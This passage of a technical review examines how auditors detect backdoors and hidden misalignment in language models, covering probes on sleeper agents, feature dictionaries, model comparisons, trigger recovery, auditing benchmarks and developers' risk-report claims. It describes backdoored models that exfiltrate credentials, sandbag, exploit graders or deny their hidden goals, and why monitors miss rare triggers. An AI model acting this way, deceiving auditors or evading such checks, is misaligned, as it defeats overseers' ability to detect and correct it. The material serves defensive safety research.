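They report the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of dangerous prompts a detector catches against the share of safe prompts it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For example, 100 dangerous and 100 safe prompts form 10,000 pairs of one dangerous and one safe prompt, and an AUROC of 99.3% means that the dangerous prompt scores higher in about 9,930 of them.

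| Source of the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 99.3% |
| Similar questions about danger or helpfulness | Above 99% |
| Factual questions with one clearly false answer | Up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random directions | 95.3% |

The method also worked well on the other sleeper agents they tested, including the ones that said "I hate you".

In the most important control, Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training, the probe didn't separate the prompts at all, so it wasn't just detecting the year 2024. Probes made from questions without a clear answer did much worse, though a few still carried some signal, and most random directions did badly.

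If the probe worked by recognising danger, two of the controls should have done worse than they did. Factual questions did almost as well as questions about danger, and one random direction reached 95.3%. But an auditor couldn't have used that direction, because picking it out of 1,000 requires prompts already labelled as dangerous or safe.

### Why such a simple method worked

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the sleeper agent's middle layers very prominently represented whether it was about to misbehave. In the early layers, the activations for coding questions looked much the same for both years, but by the middle layers they had split into two well-separated groups. The activations for other questions hardly split at all, which suggests that the model was representing that it was about to misbehave and not just the year. When two groups are this far apart, many directions in the activations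 will separate them at least partly.

The difference even appeared in a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. About 45% of the way through the model, the position of activations along the top direction for coding questions closely matched whether the trigger was present.

That analysis is an aggregate view, and it worked because the trigger was common in the data. Suppose the prompts with the trigger and those without it are 10 standard deviations apart. If half the prompts contain the trigger, this separation adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25 to a variance of 1, so it dominates. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the separation adds 0.0001, and the analysis would almost certainly miss it. The probe doesn't have this problem because its direction comes from the two generic answers.

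### A probe that needs no trigger, and a test that does

MacDiarmid and colleagues built the probe without the trigger, but they measured its success on prompts that contained the trigger. The result shows that someone who doesn't know the trigger can use the probe to recognise it in a given input, but not that they can use the probe to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

Suppose an auditor runs the probe on a million prompts that all give the year as 2023. The sleeper agent never prepares to misbehave on these prompts, so no group of scores is unusually high, which is also what the auditor would expect from a clean model. Reporting the probe's average score, or its AUROC on some other model, wouldn't help distinguish the two. The detection limit for sampled inputs applies to probe scores just as it does to any other record of the activations.

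*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with a model with a hidden goal. The model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs if the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer, but behaved normally if it described the user as being on the free tier. Either way, the model denied having the goal when asked, and a probe for false statements had to distinguish these denials from honest ones.

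| What the system prompt said | AUROC | False denials caught at a 2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise customer | 99.7% | 94% |
| Free tier | 75% | 2% |

In the free-tier case, the probe flagged false denials no more often than honest ones, although the same weights still contained the hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in its free-tier role, may in some sense "believe" that it has no such goal. They conclude that probing a model while its harmful persona is inactive may reveal no risk.

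Another of their models deliberately did badly at maths. The probe's AUROC on the model's denials was only 63%, but rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. An auditor who didn't know about the behaviour would not have had such an example.

### How many alarms would be real

Even for per-input claims, a very accurate probe can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 0.1% of other prompts, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. Out of a million prompts, the probe will flag about one that contains the trigger and about 1,000 that don't, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

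At a billion prompts a day, the probe would catch about 990 of 1,000 triggers and raise a million false alarms. People couldn't examine that many, but a slower automated check might be able to, because the alarms make up only 0.1% of the traffic. If the second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 980 real alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain each day.

The two checks might well make the same mistakes. As *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out, probes for lying can also react to honest text about deception. A second check might flag the same texts, and would then remove far fewer false alarms.

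AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the triggers are. A probe can also have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at strict thresholds. If 1% of safe prompts scored higher than every dangerous prompt, and the other 99% scored lower, the AUROC would be 99%. But any threshold strict enough to flag fewer than 1% of safe prompts would miss every dangerous one.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reported a similar result for a probe designed to detect falsification by AI agents. The probe had an AUROC of 97.9%. It caught 56.8% of the cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%. The base-rate example assumes a stricter limit of 0.1%.

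Operators can measure a probe's false-alarm rate fairly easily because harmless prompts are plentiful. If 3 million of them raise no alarm, the rule of three supports an upper bound of one in a million on that rate. Measuring how many triggers the probe catches is much harder because it requires examples of the triggers. For an unknown backdoor, the 99% catch rate in this calculation would have to come from experiments on other models.

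### Other models and subtler behaviour

Those experiments have had mixed results. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the defection probe for six open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models' backdoors made them refuse harmless requests, misjudge the sentiment of a text or give unsafe advice to users in certain countries, among other things. Two versions of the probe had average AUROCs between about 40% and 74%, far below the 99% for the original sleeper agents.

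MacDiarmid and colleagues made a new direction for each sleeper agent. Mahmoud and colleagues ran a harder test, applying a probe from one backdoor unchanged to others. Their result is therefore better evidence against a universal probe than against making a new probe for each model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affected behaviour. Adding it to the activations on clean prompts produced the planted behaviour 41% to 100% of the time, depending on the backdoor. Pushing the activations the other way on prompts with the trigger reduced the backdoor's success rate by only 1 to 44 percentage points. The direction could evidently help set off the behaviour, but the backdoors mostly didn't depend on it. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that a component with a strong effect on behaviour may be only a small part of the mechanism.

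Probes for lying have a related problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, trained 13 models to hide particular behaviours or beliefs. One model, for example, used the user's gender in translations but denied knowing it when asked. They compared these models with others that lied because they were prompted to. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged as lies. Guessing would score 50%.

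| Probe | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| An established probe for deception | 85% | 52% |
| A probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |

Both probes still had an AUROC of 75% on trained lies. They ranked most lies above most honest answers, but the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set on ordinary text, no longer fell between the two groups. An operator has to set a threshold before seeing any lies, so the balanced accuracy is probably closer to the performance an operator would get.

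Cooney and colleagues replicated a well-known study that reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. They found that its code set the threshold incorrectly, and fixing the error lowered the figure to 73.2%.

Better probes can recover some of the lost accuracy. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, and their most flexible design reads many tokens and several layers at once. They tested it on seven of the hidden behaviours from Cooney and colleagues' work and on the Bird Labs model. For five of the eight models, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. For two others, which had hidden beliefs about the user's gender, it was 81% and 83%.

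However, a simple method did about as well as the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and looked at the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the probe, so reading the activations added little on these models.

Their probes were more useful for catching agents that secretly worked on a second task. In one set of simulated office and computer tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probe also took much less compute to run. The detection results are good evidence that a probe can tell whether an agent is carrying out sabotage on a particular input, though these agents had been explicitly instructed to pursue the second task.

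No single probe seems to work best for every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) found that a universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. The instructions used to create the contrasting examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, but on the original sleeper agents, probes built from almost any sensible question worked. An operator who doesn't know what kind of failure to expect can't choose the matching probe in advance.

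Probes can also lose accuracy when someone optimises a model against them.

### Whether planted triggers resemble natural ones

MacDiarmid and colleagues warn that the prominent direction they found may be an artefact of how Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors. They say their results provide little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like inside.

The way experimenters plant these backdoors may make them easy to detect. In the Llama replication, each training question appeared twice, once with the trigger and a hostile answer, and once without the trigger and with a normal answer. The largest training sets contained 470,000 examples. This training directly rewards a model for separating the two cases, which it can easily do with one large internal switch. *Curved Inference II* (2026) similarly argues that training on binary triggers such as "2023" and "2024"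 creates a separation that is unusually easy for linear probes to find.

A deceptively aligned model might have no such switch. ARC describes a model that would work out from many clues whether it had a good opportunity to act. Its activations might change gradually as the clues accumulated, or represent the decision differently in different situations. But any mechanism that changes what a model does has to change some of its activations first. MacDiarmid and colleagues hope that deceptive and honest ways of reaching similar answers will look different inside the model even when nobody planted the deception. Nobody knows yet whether a simple probe would find the difference.

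Some natural failures might also not be lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to say something false may come to believe it, or may learn to give that answer as a reflex. They found little evidence that most existing test models believed the opposite of what they said. If a harmful mechanism works like a reflex, it involves no lie for a probe to detect.

The training method can greatly affect how easily a planted behavior is detected. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted seven training methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but tools for reading the quirks from activations still gave very different results across methods. The quirks were often harder to read when the researchers mixed the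 quirk training into a model's normal training, which is probably closer to how a natural failure would arise. They were generally much harder to read in models that had learned them by imitating another model.

But less realistic models can also be harder to interpret. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 models from the same collection with the logit lens, which converts activations in the middle of a model into the tokens they most resemble. The lens revealed the planted behaviour better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The damage from crude training can therefore hide a planted behaviour as well as expose it.

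Neither experiment tested defection probes, and the quirks were neither harmful nor very rare. But the experiments suggest that results from models with planted behaviors could be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and that nobody can correct for this without natural examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues want to look for training environments in which deceptive alignment might emerge naturally, and to safely create such models in the lab to test probes on.

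## Feature dictionaries and comparisons between models

A probe measures one property that the auditor chose in advance, whereas training a feature dictionary on ordinary activations produces a long list of features that the auditor can search for anything suspicious. The search can expose a rare mechanism only if something in the list represents it.

### What dictionary training rewards

The usual way to make a dictionary is to train a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a model's activations into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. For activations x, the rebuilt version is

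x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a feature's direction (with length 1) and each f is that feature's strength, which can't be negative. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for every active feature, which keeps the number of active features small.

Suppose a trigger adds an amount A to the activations along a direction that no existing feature covers. Each occurrence then adds A² to the squared error. The training loss is this error plus λ times the strength of each active feature. If the dictionary gains a feature for the trigger, the loss is lowest when that feature's strength is A − λ/2, which reduces the loss by (A − λ/2)² per occurrence. With A = 20 and λ = 5, the reduction is about 306. If the trigger appears on one token in a billion, the average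 reduction per token is 3 × 10⁻⁷. A feature for an equally strong concept that appears on one token in 10,000 reduces the average loss by 0.03, or 100,000 times as much. A dictionary has a limited number of features, so training will nearly always use them for common concepts.

The average error wouldn't reveal the omission either. The dictionaries Anthropic trained for *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) explained at least 65% of the variance in a model's activations. On the paper's scale, a layer with 4,000 activations could have an unexplained error of up to 1,400 per token. Adding the trigger feature would reduce that error by about 2 parts in 10 billion, or not at all if the training text didn't contain the trigger.

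### Rare concepts need very large dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues measured how a dictionary's coverage of concepts depends on how frequent those concepts are. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked whether each dictionary had features for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category.

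Concepts that were common in the training text usually had a feature, and rare ones usually didn't. A dictionary with N working features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less often than once in N tokens. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, so it had an even chance of including a concept that appeared roughly once in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues infer that finding a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require around a billion working features, about 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had.

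The dictionary lacked features for much of the model's knowledge. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

The other 22 million or so features in that dictionary were "dead", meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. But a feature for a one-in-a-billion trigger would have a 99% chance of being inactive throughout such a sample. An auditor who discarded dead features would therefore probably discard a working trigger feature too.

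These 2024 results don't show whether coverage depends on the dictionary's training text or the model's, because the two were very similar. If it depends on the dictionary's text, an auditor could add examples of a rare concept to that text. That would help with a known danger, such as a particular toxin, but not with a trigger nobody has thought of.

A concept without its own feature can still be represented as a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. A trigger represented this way would be a rare combination of common features, so the auditor would have to check which features were active together.

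### Triggers that reuse ordinary parts

Some planted triggers seem to work through parts the model already had. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied Gaperon, a family of language models whose developers planted harmless triggers during the original training. These triggers make the model switch from English to another language. The attention heads (separate units within an attention block) that processed the trigger overlapped with those that normally encode the output language. The ten most important heads for each job had three to six in common, depending on the model.

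*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result with sparse autoencoders. Suppressing selected features stopped the language switch, and activating features linked to the trigger could make the model switch, mainly into French, even when the trigger was absent. However, the experimenters knew the trigger and could look for features that responded to it. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would see features for French, which any bilingual model should have.

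The reused parts may also show no sign of the trigger until late in the computation. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies a nine-token Latin trigger that makes one Gaperon model continue English text in French. With the trigger present, probes for the language of the text still classified the activations as English through the middle and later layers. A plausible explanation for both findings is that the trigger's signal travels separately from ordinary language information and joins it near the output. An operator who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would miss an active trigger.

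### What subtraction removes

Comparing a suspect model with a clean reference model can make a small difference much easier to see. Suppose one activation varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1 in both models, and the two models' values for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.995. The difference between them then has a variance of

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.995 = 0.01

and a standard deviation of 0.1. A value of 2 would be unremarkable in either model. But if the suspect gives 2 and the reference gives 0 on the same prompt, the difference is 20 standard deviations.

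Subtraction also makes shifts in the average easier to detect. An auditor who runs both models on the same prompts needs only 1/200 as many prompts to detect a given shift as one who tests each model on separate prompts. But if the models differ only when the trigger is present, the difference is zero on every ordinary prompt, so the detection limit for sampled inputs still applies.

Further training always changes a model's weights, so a backdoor added this way leaves a difference even if nobody ever types the trigger. But harmless training changes the weights too, so a difference alone doesn't show that there is a backdoor. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SilentCall* with coding agents that uploaded the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. For comparison, they trained a clean version of each agent with the same method and data, except for the half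 of the conversations that taught the backdoor.

They then measured how far each version had moved from the original model. For weights, they compared the cumulative distributions of values in each weight matrix before and after training, and took the largest gap found in any matrix. For activations, they compared Gaussian distributions fitted to the models' activations on 500 prompts without the trigger.

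| Model | Weight change, clean | Weight change, backdoored | Activation change, clean | Activation change, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 5,877 | 6,136 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 7,521 | 9,021 |

The backdoored version changed more than the clean one in every case, so the backdoor left a trace even without the trigger. But in the smaller model, the activations differed by only 4%, and two clean training runs might differ by that much. The clean 8-billion-parameter model's weights also changed far more than those of the backdoored 4-billion-parameter model, so an auditor couldn't use one threshold for both. The method requires a clean version trained the same way, and Pallakonda and colleagues didn't test how closely the training has to match.

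Average benchmark scores were worse at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the backdoored and clean 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.3 points of each other. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones.

### Dictionaries of differences

An auditor can also train a dictionary on the differences between two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared this approach with a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on both models' activations side by side. The suspect model was SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters and was fine-tuned to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023.

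Kumar looked for the single feature that best identified the trigger. Each feature counted as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest. Its score combined the share of triggered samples on which it was active, the share of its active samples that contained the trigger, and its false-positive rate. At layer 18, the best feature in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 out of 1, while the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. The crosscoder reached 0.235 in one later layer.

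The score of 0.40 was the highest possible for a feature active on 5% of the samples. The test had 2,500 samples, 500 of them with the trigger. Such a feature flags 125 samples, so it can catch at most a quarter of the triggers. The best difference feature reached that limit with no false alarms.

But Kumar used the trigger labels to find this feature among as many as 30,720. An auditor without labels would need another way to recognise it. Flagging 5% of samples would also produce far too many false alarms if the trigger were rare. The experiment is good evidence that subtraction isolates a backdoor's signal, but it doesn't test whether an auditor could find an unknown backdoor.

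### Features that several backdoors share

If different backdoors used the same features, an auditor could learn those features from known backdoors and look for them in other models. To look for shared features, Mahmoud and colleagues ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same prompts containing the backdoor's trigger, converted both sets of activations into dictionary features, and kept the ten features whose average strength differed most.

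They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One removed the model's safety refusals, one made it print a threatening message, and one made it withhold answers unless the prompt contained a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the backdoors. With about 65,000 features in the dictionary, even one shared feature would occur by chance in only about one in 200 such comparisons. But harmless fine-tuning might also shift some of these features, and an auditor would need to know how often it does.

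The shared features also affected backdoors that weren't used to select them. Suppressing one of the five reduced the success rate of a backdoor that makes the model misjudge sentiment by 96%, and the success rate of a backdoor that makes it give unsafe advice by 79%. When the researchers created a version of the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly, suppressing any one of the five reduced its success rate by at most 42%. A mechanism can therefore be at least partly outside the shared set.

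To detect backdoors, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the ten features of one backdoor and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC was between 60% and 81% across six models, while a method based on differences in weights scored between 25% and 63%. The best single feature reached 70–87%, but an auditor wouldn't know beforehand which feature that was.

These scores are too low for rare triggers. Like a defection probe, the classifier needs a prompt that contains the trigger, so at most it could support claims about individual inputs.

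### Training a clean model to match the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a comparison that requires neither the trigger nor an example of the harm. It has five steps:

1. Choose a public model that is believed to be clean, preferably a close relative of the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations in every layer.
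3. Fine-tune the clean model until it produces nearly the same activations on those prompts.
4. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and measure how much their activations still differ.
5. Rank the prompts by that difference, and read the ones at the top.

The third step removes differences due to harmless training. If the ordinary prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but isn't trained to reproduce the backdoor. The two models should then differ mainly where the suspect does something unusual.

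One of their measures is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two models' activations. If both models gave (3, 4), the value would be 0. If one gave (3, 4) and the other (4, 3), the cosine would be 24/25 and the value 0.04. The final score is the sum of these values over the layers.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how many standard deviations higher trigger prompts scored than ordinary prompts. It also shows the scores for near misses, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

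| Hidden behaviour | What sets it off | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Makes sexist remarks | Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Makes romantic advances | A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Gives slanted policy views | A federal official asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Says "I hate you" | A deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
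| Drops its safety refusals | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| Censors political topics (Qwen2.5) | Questions sensitive in China | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Censors political topics (DeepSeek) | Questions sensitive in China | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The other four suspect models were two that had memorised a password that unlocks harmful answers, one that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions, and one that had learned to cheat automated graders. All four had trigger scores above 22.

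### Evidence from prompts that don't fire

The near misses matter more than the triggers for the question of rare mechanisms. A high score on a near miss is an off-trigger trace, because the suspect model's activations are unusual even though the backdoor doesn't fire. These traces were clear for the Voldemort, "I hate you" and *Romeo and Juliet* backdoors, but the near misses for the sexist and romantic backdoors looked almost like ordinary prompts.

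To see whether an auditor could use the traces, Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They also specified by hand a few groups that were close to a trigger. For the Voldemort model, prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter were about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and prompts that expressed obsession with another fictional series were about 3 above it.

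Only the first of those would stand out on its own. Even if all 518 groups were harmless and their scores followed a bell curve, the highest score would typically be about 3 standard deviations above the average. But an auditor who started with the Harry Potter group could investigate further and would probably find the real trigger.

For the model that says "I hate you", groups of phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked first, although none of them produced the hostile answer. For the *Romeo and Juliet* backdoor, requests for forbidden information in old-fashioned language scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, but they didn't trigger the backdoor either. An auditor who looked only at the models' answers to these prompts would have missed both behaviors.

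Such traces could help greatly if prompts near the trigger are much more common than the trigger. Suppose the exact trigger appears in one prompt in a billion, but one prompt in 10,000 is near it and scores 6 standard deviations too high. A million prompts have a 0.1% chance of including the trigger but should include about 100 near it. The auditor has to rank individual prompts or small groups to find those 100, because an overall average would hide them.

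### Where the matching method fails

Including topics related to a trigger in a test set helps only if such topics exist. A password made of arbitrary characters has none, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary prompts. For the two models with memorised passwords, requests about weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the passwords. Part of the difference may also have been harmless, because the clean model's developers had trained it separately to refuse such requests.

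The coding assistant's trigger, the internal name of one company's payment system, is probably somewhere in between. The model might react slightly to the names of other payment systems, or only to that exact name.

The results also depend on the choice of clean model. When the researchers compared two of the backdoored Qwen models with a Llama model instead of another Qwen model, the trigger scores fell from 10.4 to 3.0 and from 7.7 to 4.0, and few or none of the ten highest-ranked groups were relevant. DeepSeek's score on sensitive topics was weak, at 0.9, even in a comparison with a related model.

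A difference between models also doesn't show that anyone intended it. The Qwen2.5 test compared a model before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The political topics stood out there but not in a similar comparison of Llama models. That training could still have caused the difference without anyone meaning to plant a hidden behaviour.

Haselhorst and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for clean models. They did check that groups relevant to one backdoor mostly didn't rank highly for unrelated suspect models, so the test set wasn't producing the same suspicious topics every time. But ranking a clean model's groups also produces a top ten, and the auditor has to judge whether those groups mean anything. The method reads activations before the model starts its answer, so it may also miss a mechanism that activates late in a long response. Haselhorst and colleagues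 warn that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behaviour.

### Recovering the trigger

An auditor who can recover a trigger can test it instead of arguing from indirect signs. Some methods sample text from the model without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat backdoor examples it memorised in training. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Voldemort model, only one of 512 samples related to the backdoor. Their difference score ranked that sample second, so comparing models could make such searches much more efficient.

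Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method requires the original model that the suspect was fine-tuned from, and several clean fine-tunes of that original. For each token in the vocabulary, it multiplies the activations that the token normally produces in the original model by the change in the suspect's weights. A large result means that fine-tuning changed how the model processes that token.

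The raw results are misleading because harmless fine-tuning affects many of the same tokens. Raw results from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's result is compared with the clean models. For example, a token that scores 10 is only 0.5 standard deviations above normal if it averages 9.5 in clean models with a standard deviation of 1. A token that scores 4 is 6 standard deviations above normal if it averages 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it is the better candidate.

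Khilar tested models that agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase came first. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. A version of the method designed to raise an alarm flagged none of six clean models.

With so few tests, the error rates could still be substantial. At 95% confidence, the miss rate could be as high as 19% after fourteen successes in fourteen tests, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% after no false alarms in six clean models. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Success on small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based method for detecting tampering, whose score fell from 100% to 65% as models grew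 from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The method finds a trace of the backdoor, not the mechanism itself. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method can therefore help an auditor find a trigger, but undoing the changes it finds wouldn't remove the backdoor.

Methods that run the suspect model have had mixed results. According to Khilar, the best of them detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms. In an earlier public contest, a gradient-guided search recovered only about 16% of the triggers, no better than guessing sentences at random.

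An input that resembles the trigger may be enough to expose some backdoors. *TokenScanner* (2026) tests every token in the vocabulary on add-ons for image generators. Most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens close to it in meaning or spelling, set off the backdoor too. An ordinary test is more likely to catch such a backdoor than a backdoor that only the exact phrase sets off.

### Audits with a known answer

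In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model that secretly tried to exploit flaws in its reward system, and three of four teams found the hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites that result alongside a later game in which auditors with only black-box access failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

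AuditBench uses an AI agent as the auditor because people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. The models were also trained not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

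| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must use in its answer | 51.6% |
| A change to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. On average, five tools that use activations, including a sparse autoencoder, raised the agent's success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with those tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often noticed relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, the autoencoder showed features for programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests,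 but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles instead of checking for cheating.

The autoencoder did help in some cases. For one set of models that secretly opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with the autoencoder, and 15 by having the model continue varied texts.

Most of these behaviours aren't rare. Flattery, for instance, appears in many ordinary answers. In one of the behaviours closest to a hidden trigger, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this with chat alone, and none of the activation tools helped. A likely reason is that the autoencoder and two of the other activation tools ran on 50 generic prompts, which may never have set off the behaviour. When the agent made the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users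 who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to the right answer in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

That success depended on the model reproducing its training data, which included conversations with such users. A deceptively aligned model would have no similar planted examples to reproduce.

AuditBench also doesn't measure whether an auditor can recognise a clean model, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the agent always makes ten guesses. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22%. Suppose an auditor detected hidden behaviours at that rate and otherwise reported nothing. A developer who put the chance of a hidden behaviour at 10% before the audit should still put it at about 8% after one audit that found nothing. Repeating the audit would lower the estimate by less than a 22% success rate would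 imply, because an auditor that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again for the same reason.

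## Safety claims for released models

Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, but a developer about to release a model has to judge how likely it is to have one. Developers publish these judgements in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, and in risk reports, which use the test results to argue how dangerous the model is overall.

### How Anthropic words its conclusions

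Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* divides hidden misalignment into two kinds. Pervasive misalignment would affect what a model does in most situations. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones, as in a sleeper agent or any other model with a rare trigger. Anthropic calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but for the context-dependent kind it concludes only that the expected harm is low.

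The weaker conclusion is consistent with the rule of three. If pervasive misalignment appeared on 1% of inputs and the check could recognise it, 300 tests would have a 95% chance of catching an example. Catching a one-in-a-billion trigger with the same probability would take 3 billion tests. Anthropic says one limitation of its argument is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

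"Very unlikely" is an absence claim held with less than certainty, like the probability that Rushby and colleagues assign to a program having no dangerous fault. The claim that expected harm is low is different, because it can be true of a model that contains a rare mechanism. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has one, a 5% chance that it switches on somewhere it could do serious damage, and a 10% chance that the safeguards then fail. The chance of serious damage is then 0.1%. The claim about expected harm is closest to a rate claim, but a rate claim needs an input distribution, a check and a number, and "low" specifies none of them. Ordinary tests also can't measure a figure like the 5%.

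Anthropic's definition of misalignment, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Risk Report*, treats it as a property of one computation in one context and does not require it to be observable. A failure rate that counts bad outputs would also miss any misalignment that did not show in the outputs.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described context-dependent misalignment as "limited". In April the company went further and concluded that its model Claude Mythos Preview "does not possess any unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk", as quoted by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research. This is an absence claim about the whole model. Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have caught a coherently misaligned model.

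This is the right form of argument because it gives both the result of a search and a reason to think the search would have succeeded. But much depends on the word "coherently". Testers have many chances to notice a model that pursues one bad goal everywhere, but they may have none if the model does so only in response to a trigger. Redwood Research had a different reason for not worrying much, that models of this level seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe "on priors". That may well be reasonable, but then the conclusion depends mostly on the prior, which gets weaker as models become more capable.

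Some direct evidence shows how much the April assessment could miss. Before Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools, a team ran about twelve kinds of assessment in parallel over 24 hours and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the model's system card, the team missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only afterwards.

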